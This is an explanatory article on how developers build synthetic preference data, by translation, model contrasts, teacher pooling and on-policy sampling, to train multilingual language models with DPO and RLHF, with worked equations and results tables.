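# Synthetic preference data for training multilingual language models

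## Preference training and the shortage of data outside English

Preference data for training language models consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two answers, a better one (the chosen answer) and a worse one (the rejected answer). Preference training on these pairs makes a model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. The data is synthetic when machines produce the answers, the labels that mark which answer is better, or both. Human judgement is usually the scarce part, since even datasets called human preference data mostly contain answers that a model wrote and a person compared.

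English has large collections of human preference comparisons. Most other languages have few or none, and developers fill the gap with translation systems, other models' answers and automatic scores.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Language models are usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage in any language the text covered well, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer them, and preference training then refines how it answers.

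*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the usual reference for this order. Hired labelers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model further with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

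SFT trains a model to reproduce a target answer word by word. Its cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of the target answer, and π_θ is the probability that the model gives it after everything that came before. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the sum, so it pushes up the probability of exactly the words in the target, including any unnatural wording that a translator, human or machine, left there.

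The SFT loss uses only answers the model should copy, so the model sees no examples of answers to avoid. Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) went beyond SFT in *Okapi*, the first RLHF system for many languages, because they argued that low-ranked answers also carry information.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them to a measure of quality. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

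$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the winning answer and y_l is the losing one. Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to win. An answer whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point difference raises that to 95%.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers often start from the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the resulting model to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all pairs.

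Since only differences between scores count, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. Preference pairs therefore train a reward model to compare two answers to the same Swahili prompt, but they don't determine how either score relates to the score of an answer to a Spanish prompt.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

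$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model produces. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards poor text that receives high scores. It may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

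The classic way to optimize this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is an online method, meaning that the model keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model keeps scoring them. This requires a lot of computing time and enough memory to hold several networks at once.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to reach the same optimum from the pairs alone. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), begins with a known solution to the objective above. For any reward r, the best possible model is

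$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and grows faster when β is small. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 at β = 0.1, but by only 1.1 at β = 1. Z(x) is a normalising sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation to calculate in practice.

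The next step is to turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the model, the reference model and the pairs:

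$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. Here ρ(y) is the probability of an answer y under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Each of the two terms inside the bracket, β times the log of that ratio, is an implicit reward. The language model thus doubles as its own reward model.

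Suppose β is 0.1. After some training, the log-ratio of the chosen answer is +2, so the model now assigns it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio of the rejected answer is −1, so its probability has dropped to about 37% of what it was. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the margin between them is 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57. The loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.55. Before training, when the two models were identical, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

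*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.5 for DPO on a model of 23 languages. With that β, the same log-ratios would give a loss of only 0.20. At this higher setting, a small change from the reference model is enough to make the loss low, so the model stays closer to the reference.

Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one would also produce a margin of 0.3. The loss would be the same, even though the chosen answer had become less likely than it was at the start of training. DPO can therefore widen the gap between two answers without making the better one more likely.

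Pairs that the model still orders wrongly also get more weight in each update. A pair's weight is σ applied to the difference between the implicit rewards, rejected minus chosen. In the worked example the weight is 0.43, and with the two log-ratios swapped it would be 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate. The weighting has a drawback with machine-labelled pairs, because a pair with reversed labels resembles a mistake by the model and so gets the larger weight.

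DPO is an offline method. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the model generates no new answers during training. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both answers in each pair. When the pairs come from another source, as multilingual pairs often do, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, so that the reference model resembles the source of the data.

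DPO matched or outperformed PPO in English tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much less complex and more stable to train, which helps explain why it appeals to groups working on many languages with modest budgets.

### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used scheme for ranking languages by how much usable text and labelled data they have. The scheme sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, based on the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which serves as the measure of unlabelled text.

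| Class | Languages | Data available in 2020 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Plenty of both kinds | English, Spanish, Japanese |
| 4 | 18 | Much unlabelled text, fewer labelled sets | Russian, Hungarian, Korean |
| 3 | about 28 | Strong web presence, too few labelled sets | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
| 2 | 19 | A small number of labelled sets | Swahili, Zulu, Lao |
| 1 | 222 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labels | Fijian, Bhojpuri, Navajo |
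| 0 | 2,191 | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora |

On a three-step scale, classes 5 and 4 are high-resource, class 3 is medium and the rest are low. Spanish is therefore high-resource, Indonesian medium and Swahili low. Wolof, a language of Senegal and its neighbours, is also low-resource. Joshi and colleagues point out that Wolof also has a rare pattern of negation that only 38 languages share, and that language tools trained on few examples of such patterns may handle them badly.

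Lai and colleagues instead classified languages by their share of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted a language as high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium if it was between 0.1% and 1%, and low if it was below 0.1%. Spanish (4.5%) and Indonesian (0.8%) stay in the groups Joshi and colleagues gave them, but Hungarian moves from high to medium and Bengali from medium to low. A result for "low-resource languages" in one study may therefore concern languages that another study calls medium.

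Languages with more speakers do not always have more web data. Hindi has 602 million speakers but makes up 0.16% of CommonCrawl, while Dutch has 30 million and makes up 2.1%.

### How few human comparisons exist

Preference data is scarcer than text. In 2024, Dang and colleagues called high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent" in many languages, which they attributed to the expense and time of human annotation. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) still describes large-scale comparison data as limited to a handful of high-resource languages.

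HelpSteer3-Preference, a human-annotated dataset published by Wang, Zeng and colleagues in 2025, has over 40,000 samples across a range of tasks, but only some of them are multilingual. CARE, another human-annotated dataset from 2025, contains native speakers' preferences and centres on cultural knowledge. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) combined the training portions of the two datasets and obtained 4,885 samples in 14 languages, none of them English.

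| Language | Samples | Language | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,197 | German | 107 |
| Japanese | 890 | Russian | 107 |
| Arabic | 643 | Italian | 93 |
| Korean | 212 | Dutch | 50 |
| Spanish | 182 | Vietnamese | 43 |
| French | 167 | Polish | 42 |
| Portuguese | 111 | Indonesian | 41 |

Chinese, Japanese and Arabic account for three quarters of the total. Five languages have fewer than 100 samples each. Even Spanish, which Joshi and colleagues count among the seven best-supplied languages, has only 182. No language in the bottom three classes, which include Swahili and Wolof, has any. For comparison, Dang and colleagues used between 50,000 and 230,000 prompts in their preference runs.

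The 4,885 samples do not include all existing human preference data, such as the Community Alignment dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025. But they show what a research group could assemble from two well-known sources. When Guo and colleagues trained three small models on the combined set with plain DPO, the average score over five benchmarks rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. Two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice knowledge tests, on which none of the methods they compared changed the scores much, so the average probably understates the effect on open-ended answers.

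### Okapi, the first attempt in many languages

Okapi (2023) was an early attempt to address the shortage. Lai and colleagues wanted to run the full RLHF sequence in 26 languages besides English, and they used a commercial model instead of human labour at each step.

They began with 52,000 English instructions from Alpaca, an existing machine-generated set, and generated 106,000 more in the same way. ChatGPT translated all 158,000, with their answers, into each target language. The researchers chose to translate English answers rather than have ChatGPT write new ones in languages such as Nepali, because they expected it to invent more facts and make more reasoning errors outside English.

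To produce comparison data for each language, the team fine-tuned a model on the translated Alpaca instructions and sampled its responses to 42,000 of the newer prompts. ChatGPT ranked four responses at a time, translating the prompt and responses into English in one turn and ranking the English versions for correctness, coherence and naturalness in the next, with no ties. This uses ChatGPT's strength in English, but it is an odd way to judge naturalness because a clumsy Telugu sentence can become a smooth English one in translation. The team trained a reward model for each language on these rankings and ran PPO on the remaining 64,000 prompts. According to the longer version of the paper, Lai and colleagues set the KL coefficient at 0.05 and updated only the top four layers of the language model during PPO.

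ChatGPT, rather than people, judged the answers, despite the "human feedback" in the method's name. The comparison with SFT was still reasonable because the SFT models trained on all 158,000 translated examples and the RLHF models drew on the same pool. The scores below are percentages of correct answers for models based on BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters. ARC covers school science, HellaSwag covers everyday common sense, and MMLU covers academic and professional knowledge.

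| Test | Language group | Base model | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | High | 31.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| ARC | Medium | 27.7 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| ARC | Low | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.6 |
| HellaSwag | High | 43.8 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| HellaSwag | Medium | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.9 |
| HellaSwag | Low | 30.3 | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| MMLU | High | 27.5 | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| MMLU | Medium | 27.1 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| MMLU | Low | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

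RLHF beat SFT by about two points on ARC and HellaSwag in the high and medium groups, and by about one point in the low group. With LLaMA, a stronger base model, RLHF's average lead across 14 languages was 2.1 points on ARC and 2.5 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the lead was below one point with either base model.

These gains are small, and the tests are a weak measure. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and BLOOM scored barely above that on MMLU in every language group and on ARC in the low-resource group. A model at that level has little knowledge for any tuning method to bring out. ChatGPT also translated the test questions. Multiple-choice accuracy evaluates preference training only indirectly, since the training is meant to improve the answers people read.

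Dang and colleagues report that two later models without any preference training outperform Okapi. The first, described in *Aya Model* (2024), covers 101 languages and went through SFT only, on a mixture of templates, translated data and human annotations. The second, Aya 23 8B, is a more recent SFT-only model for 23 languages. They suspect that Okapi's data is the cause, because translation leaves artefacts and reusing the same translated material across languages reduces variety.

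They offer this as a hypothesis, and it only partly fits Okapi. Okapi's models learned to write responses from translated examples, but they wrote the ranked responses directly in the target language, so the preference pairs themselves were not translated.

Other differences could account for much of the gap. The first Aya model has 13 billion parameters and Okapi has 7 billion. Size matters, since Aya's average accuracy on a group of unseen tasks rose from 45.9% with 1.2 billion parameters to 73.9% with 13 billion. Aya 23 8B is close to Okapi in size but starts from a newer and better base model. No one compared the systems using the same base model. The gap shows that a stronger base with broad SFT data can outweigh the gain from Okapi's preference stage, which was never more than a few points. It does not show that the preference stage did harm, and Okapi's own comparison with SFT suggests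 that it helped.

Dang and colleagues tested this more directly by preference-training Aya 23 8B on new synthetic pairs. Their best version won 54.4% of comparisons with the original model, averaged over the 23 languages, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Okapi's rankings have stayed in use longer than its models. Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a method for languages with as few as 100 preference samples, but they train and test it partly on Okapi, which has more than 40,000 pairs in each language. They simulate scarcity by using only a fraction of the pairs in the target language. They then pick the winning answers with a reward model trained on the full preference data, so a high win rate on Okapi's languages means agreement with ChatGPT's 2023 rankings.

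## Preference pairs made by translation and by other models

Okapi's models generated new answers in every target language. Translating an existing English preference set takes less work. A developer machine-translates each prompt and its chosen and rejected answers, and keeps the English label. Translating UltraFeedback Binarized, a popular English set, into Indonesian would produce 61,135 pairs, compared with the 41 Indonesian samples in the human-annotated collection described above.

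### Translationese and repeated content

Translated text usually carries traces of the source language, which linguists call translationese. It can be accurate and grammatical but still sound unnatural. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) gives the example "a silly thing happened". The word-for-word translation is *en fånig sak hände*, but idiomatic Swedish is *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). Some literal translations also lose the meaning, as when a small translation system turned "this dope watch" into "this drug watch".

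Kunz and colleagues collected 600 English sentences from film subtitles, each with a Swedish machine translation that shows translationese and a more idiomatic version by a native speaker. They then checked which version 16 language models, with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, rated as more probable per token. When the input contained only the Swedish, the models rated the human version as more probable in 46% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt also contained the English sentence and asked for a translation, the range fell to 32% to 49%. The annotator had picked sentences where the machine translation was visibly unnatural, so a model that captures idiomatic Swedish well should score well above 50%. Subtitles are full of slang and idiom, so the bias towards translationese may be weaker in plainer prose.

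SFT on translated answers would strengthen this leaning. Translated preference pairs have a less direct effect, because both answers have gone through the same translation system and DPO's loss depends on the difference between them. Unnatural patterns that appear equally in both answers should therefore largely cancel out. They return if the developer first fine-tunes on the chosen answers, as Rafailov and colleagues advise for such pairs.

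Translation also repeats content across languages. If a developer translates 50,000 English pairs into 22 languages, the set has more than a million pairs but only 50,000 different questions, most of them about what English speakers wanted to know. One remedy is to translate a different sample of prompts into each language.

### Whether the ranking survives translation

Keeping the English label makes sense only if the better answer is still better after translation. *MuRating* (2025), a method for rating the quality of pretraining documents in many languages, makes this assumption explicitly. It sets the probability that translated document A beats translated document B equal to the probability for the English originals. Comparisons are more robust than absolute scores because a translator can make both texts worse without changing their order. But a translator can also damage one answer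 more than the other. An answer preferred for its wit or tone is more vulnerable to this than one preferred for its correct arithmetic.

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested the premise with native speakers. They started with RewardBench, an English test set in which people have validated which of two answers to each prompt is better, and translated it into 23 languages with Google Translate. Native speakers of three of these languages then saw a sample of translated pairs in random order and marked the answer they preferred. The table gives the share of pairs on which they agreed with the English label, before and after the team cleaned the data.

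| Language | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Both columns measure more than translation quality. The cleaning removed prompts with several translation errors or with concepts specific to English, but the team also discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated labels, which raises agreement by itself. Most of the disagreements had little to do with translation and came from safety prompts on which an annotator chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The study also had no control group of English speakers, who would have disagreed with some labels too.

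The results make it likely that most rankings stay the same after translation when the translator is good and one response is clearly better. But Gureja and colleagues found some pairs whose preference flipped in another language. DPO gives more weight to reversed labels, so these pairs are especially harmful. All three languages have good machine translation, so we cannot assume the figures hold for Swahili or Wolof.

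The choice of translator also affects results. Reward models did 1% to 3% better on the Google translations of the benchmark than on translations by NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model from Meta. In *MPO* (2025), which deals with safety pairs, the results of standard training methods varied considerably with the size of the NLLB model that translated the data.

A translated set also inherits the flaws of the English one. *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many methods treat the English answer as the standard for other languages even when it is poor. CM-Align therefore selects the English reference answers for consistency before building pairs in other languages.

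### Contrasting two models

Dang and colleagues used translated answers as a source of rejected answers because translated text is weaker. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and translated them with NLLB 3.3B into the 22 other languages that Aya 23 8B supports. Two of Cohere's models then answered each prompt. Command, which is proficient mainly in English, answered in English, and the team translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. A reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer.

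In an invented German example of the steps, the English prompt is a request for a short text message telling a friend that the sender can't make dinner tonight.

1. NLLB translates the request into German.
2. Command answers the English version: "So sorry, I can't make it to dinner tonight. Rain check?" In translation this becomes *Es tut mir so leid, ich kann es heute Abend nicht zum Abendessen schaffen. Regenscheck?* The last word means nothing to most German readers.
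3. Command R+ answers the German version: *Ich schaffe es heute leider nicht zum Essen. Holen wir das bald nach?* ("Unfortunately I can't make dinner today. Shall we make up for it soon?")
4. The reward model gives the translated message 0.7 and the German one 1.9. The German message becomes the chosen answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.2 means a 77% chance that a judge would prefer it.

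The two messages served the same purpose about equally well before translation, so they differ in the finished pair by the quality of their German.

The team assembled four training sets from these pairs. One has 50,000 English prompts. Another has 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The last two cover all 23 languages, one with about 2,200 prompts per language and the other with 10,000.

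Other groups can't simply copy the recipe with the same models, because Cohere's terms of use prohibit training on its models' output. Dang and colleagues needed a special exception.

### What the two-model pairs teach

The reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of cases. Always rejecting the translated answer, whatever the prompt, would therefore reproduce 91% of the labels. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is mostly a proxy for whether an answer was translated, and they planned in part to steer the model away from translationese.

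The pairs are hard to interpret because, outside English, every translated answer also came from the weaker model. The labels may teach the model being trained to be more helpful, to avoid the style of translated text, or both. Other experiments show that a difference in either helpfulness or style would be enough to train on.

Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Arbitrage*, isolated the effect of translation by keeping the model the same. They fine-tuned one copy of Aya 23 8B on answers that Llama 3 wrote directly in seven languages, and another on Llama 3's English answers, translated into the other six. The copy trained on direct answers did better, with a 48.9% relative increase in win rate. The experiment used SFT rather than preference training, but it shows how much translation can hurt performance.

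Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, isolated the effect of model strength, working in English without translation. For every prompt, the chosen answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. No judge checked the labels. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs with DPO matched Tülu 3, a leading open model of the time, on a suite of 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's preference data used answers from much larger models and scores from GPT-4o.

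In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, DPO amplified a difference in style between the chosen and rejected answers far beyond anything in the data. The chosen answer in each pair had three sections with bold headings, and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model already wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer. After DPO it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the same three-section answers lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. When both answers in a pair had three sections, DPO left the average almost unchanged at 6.1.

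By the same logic, DPO on the two-model pairs should push a model away from translated style, perhaps until its answers sound less translated than the chosen ones. That would help a German or Turkish user, but it wouldn't make the answers more accurate or complete. Model strength probably contributes too, because the English pairs contain no translated text, and DPO on those alone clearly improved the model's English and slightly improved its other languages.

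Separating the two effects would require translations of Command R+'s English answers and answers that Command wrote directly in German or Turkish. None of the four training sets includes either.

### Pooling several teachers

Answers don't need to be translated if several models write them directly in the target language. Odumakinde and colleagues call their version of this method multilingual arbitrage, because it takes advantage of different models being good at different languages. They used nine teacher models of roughly 8 billion parameters each: three general models (Aya 23, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), four they had trained on groups of related languages, one Chinese specialist and one Turkish specialist.

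The researchers translated 10,000 English prompts into six other languages, for a total of 70,000, and compared three ways of choosing a teacher for each prompt. Fixed routing sends every prompt in a language to the model known to be best at that language, here one of the language-group models. Reward-based routing generates an answer from each of the nine teachers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Learned routing trains a small model to predict the rewards from the prompt alone, so only one teacher has to generate an answer instead of nine.

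Under reward-based routing, the choice of teacher varied widely by language. Llama 3 supplied 60% of the English answers but a much smaller share in other languages, and Aya 23 supplied 53% of the Arabic answers. The Chinese specialist was chosen for 30.7% of the Chinese prompts, but the Turkish specialist was chosen for only 0.6% of the Turkish ones, so a model built for one language isn't necessarily the best teacher for it.

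Odumakinde and colleagues used the selected answers for SFT, not for preference pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, student models trained with reward-based routing improved on those trained by a single teacher by 56.5% on average. The gain was 34.7% with fixed routing and 25.6% with learned routing. Against the best single teacher, Gemma 2, the gain was 28.1% with reward-based routing and 3.2% with learned routing.

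These percentages are relative, so they look larger than they would in points. The reward-based student's win rate against a student of randomly assigned teachers was 30.6 percentage points higher than its loss rate, which the team reports as a 119.5% improvement. Both figures are consistent with it winning about 56% of comparisons and losing about 26%.

Length is a possible confounder, since AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The original Aya 23 wrote 76 tokens per answer, students of single teachers about 144, and the learned-routing student 242. But length can't explain why reward-based routing had the largest gains, because its answers were only 14% longer than those from single teachers.

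Gains over single teachers were larger in Turkish and Ukrainian (56.1%), which the team classes as medium-resource, than in the five high-resource languages (35.7%). The student data contained no low-resource languages.

SFT uses only the best of the nine answers. In *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) also use the worst one. Aya Expanse is a pair of models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that cover the same 23 languages as Aya 23. In the first stage of preference training, the highest-scoring answer from the arbitrage pool is the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one is the rejected answer. The later rounds use the model's own answers.

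Both answers in such a pair were written in the target language, so the label no longer reflects whether an answer was translated. The reward model has more influence because it chooses both answers, and choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring ones also magnifies its errors. Suppose nine answers are equally good and the reward model's scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of one point. Two answers drawn at random would differ by 1.1 points on average, but the highest and lowest scores of the nine would differ by about 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a three-point gap corresponds to a 95% preference, but here the gap would come entirely from noise. Real answers differ in quality, so most pairs carry some signal, but a wide gap in scores is weaker evidence when it comes from a large pool.

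Rejected answers can also be too bad to be useful. If the lowest-scoring answer breaks off halfway or is in the wrong language, training on the pair teaches the model to avoid a mistake it may never make.

Dang, Singh and colleagues report that preference training as a whole added 7.1 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B. They give no separate figure for the best-and-worst pairs.

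*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline that combines the teachers' answers instead of choosing among them. For Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model trained on 70 languages, three large models answered some of the prompts. One of the three then combined the strongest parts of the answers into a new one. This suits languages in which one teacher is fluent and another gets the facts right. The pipeline produces a single answer to imitate, so building a preference pair would still require a rejected answer.

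### Improving the prompts

All of these recipes start with prompts translated from English, so a model can answer in perfect German but still be answering a question written by an American. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote the prompts before any model answered them.

They started with 187,000 English prompts from real users and translated a separate sample of up to 10,000 into each of 12 languages spoken in Europe, including Spanish, German, Basque and Welsh. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote the translations in up to two steps. The first removed traces of translation, and the second either adapted the prompt to local culture or made the task harder.

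Mora and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about food for Thanksgiving. The naturalness step replaces "Thanksgiving" with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, and the answer changes from American dishes to bread, fruit, pumpkin and potatoes. Cultural adaptation moves the question to Christmas in Germany, which matters more there. The difficulty step asks for a shopping list for the side dishes. Even the mildest rewrite changes the question, so a German who wanted to cook an American Thanksgiving dinner would get the wrong answer.

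The same Gemma model answered the rewritten prompts, and the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on the results. In the table, the scores for Global-MMLU (knowledge) and MGSM (school mathematics) are percentages of correct answers. The last two columns give win rates against the model trained on plain translated prompts, for hard user requests (mArenaHard) and creative writing (PolyWrite).

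| Prompts | Global-MMLU | MGSM | mArenaHard | PolyWrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 52.5 | 56.2 | – | – |
| Naturalness | 53.1 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| Naturalness, then culture | 57.9 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Naturalness, then difficulty | 54.5 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| Half culture, half difficulty | 57.2 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 66.9 |

More natural wording improved open-ended writing but hardly changed the knowledge and mathematics scores. Changing the content of the prompts had a much larger effect. The harder prompts produced answers more than twice as long, so the model trained on them also saw about twice as much text in the target languages, which may explain part of its gain. Length can't explain the gains from the culturally adapted prompts, because their answers were slightly shorter than those to the translated prompts.

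The method depends on how well the translator and the rewriting model handle the language. In Basque and Welsh, where translation quality was much poorer, the naturalness step alone gave worse mathematics results than plain translation. Human judges confirmed the advantage of the mixed set in creative writing, but only in two high-resource languages. The prompts in both open-ended tests were translated from English, which may have favoured the baseline.

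Mora and colleagues tested SFT only. Better prompts could equally be used to build preference pairs, but their experiments don't measure whether the gains would carry over to preference training. Salamanca and colleagues have since adopted the three rewrites for part of Tiny Aya's conversational data. They choose the translator and the rewriting model for each language based on measured translation quality.

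### Post-edited translations

Professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, and the corrections amount to preference data. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) built pairs this way from two existing datasets in *CAPO*. The prompt asks for a translation of an English sentence, the corrected version is the chosen answer, and the raw machine output is the rejected one. They used 100 pairs for each of eight target languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

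In one German pair, the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated and the editor replaced it with *Verräter* ("traitor"). The two sentences are otherwise identical, so the pair isolates a single mistake identified by a person. None of the other recipes includes such a precise human judgement. But the corrected sentence is still an edited machine translation, and it may contain some translationese.

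If the machine's draft was already good, the editor may change nothing. Pokharel and colleagues print one example in which the chosen and rejected German sentences are identical. Such a pair has no effect on DPO training because its two implicit rewards are always equal. A simple check for identical answers would remove these pairs.

The pairs also cover only one task. They teach a model which translation of a sentence is better, which would not obviously help it answer questions. Ordinary DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 7.03 to 7.09 on a conversation test in seven languages, scored from 1 to 10. CAPO, the modified loss that Pokharel and colleagues propose, reached 7.40 with the same pairs.

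Pokharel and colleagues turned to post-edited text partly because, they write, none of the earlier multilingual preference datasets had been publicly released. They name four, including the one by Dang and colleagues, which would be awkward to release anyway because Cohere bans training with its models' output. But their claim is wrong about synthetic multilingual preference data in general. Their list omits Okapi, whose public repository, *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages with Reinforcement Learning*, includes the response rankings that Lin and colleagues later used.

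## Preference pairs made from the model's own answers

A model can write both answers in a preference pair. It samples each token from the probabilities it has learned, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and some are better than others. The developer only needs a way to tell which is better.

Without that label, the answers have nothing to teach. If a model trains by SFT on its own randomly sampled answers, the updates cancel out on average:

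$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Training a model on its own sampled answers pushes up the probability of each one, but the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so these effects cancel out on average. Preference pairs avoid this cancellation because training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

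On-policy data consists of answers written by the model being trained. It suits multilingual work because nobody has to translate the answers, and the rejected ones contain mistakes the model makes. But a model that can't write fluent Wolof won't produce a good chosen answer in Wolof, no matter how many answers it generates.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues argue that a model can improve by learning to prefer answers no better than those it already gives. SFT on such answers would not help and might hurt. But according to their delta learning hypothesis, preference training can still take the model beyond the chosen answer, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair (the delta) and extrapolates. The bold headings described earlier are an extreme case.

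To test this on general quality, the team used Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen answers and took the rejected ones from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The scores are averages over eight English benchmarks.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers chosen | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers chosen | 63.2 |

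The gain from DPO was only 0.4 points. Reversing the labels lowered the score by 0.7 points, which suggests the gain came from which answer was labeled as preferred and not from DPO training itself. In another experiment, both answers in each pair came from models weaker than the one being trained. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Learning from either of two teacher models alone can make a student model worse, but if one teacher is better than the other, the difference between them is still a useful training signal. In their larger language-model experiments, the chosen answers could be worse than the trained model's own, but not by much. Once the answers met that threshold, the size of the gap between chosen and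 rejected answers mattered most. A model's own best answers meet the threshold automatically.

### Sampling and scoring in seven languages

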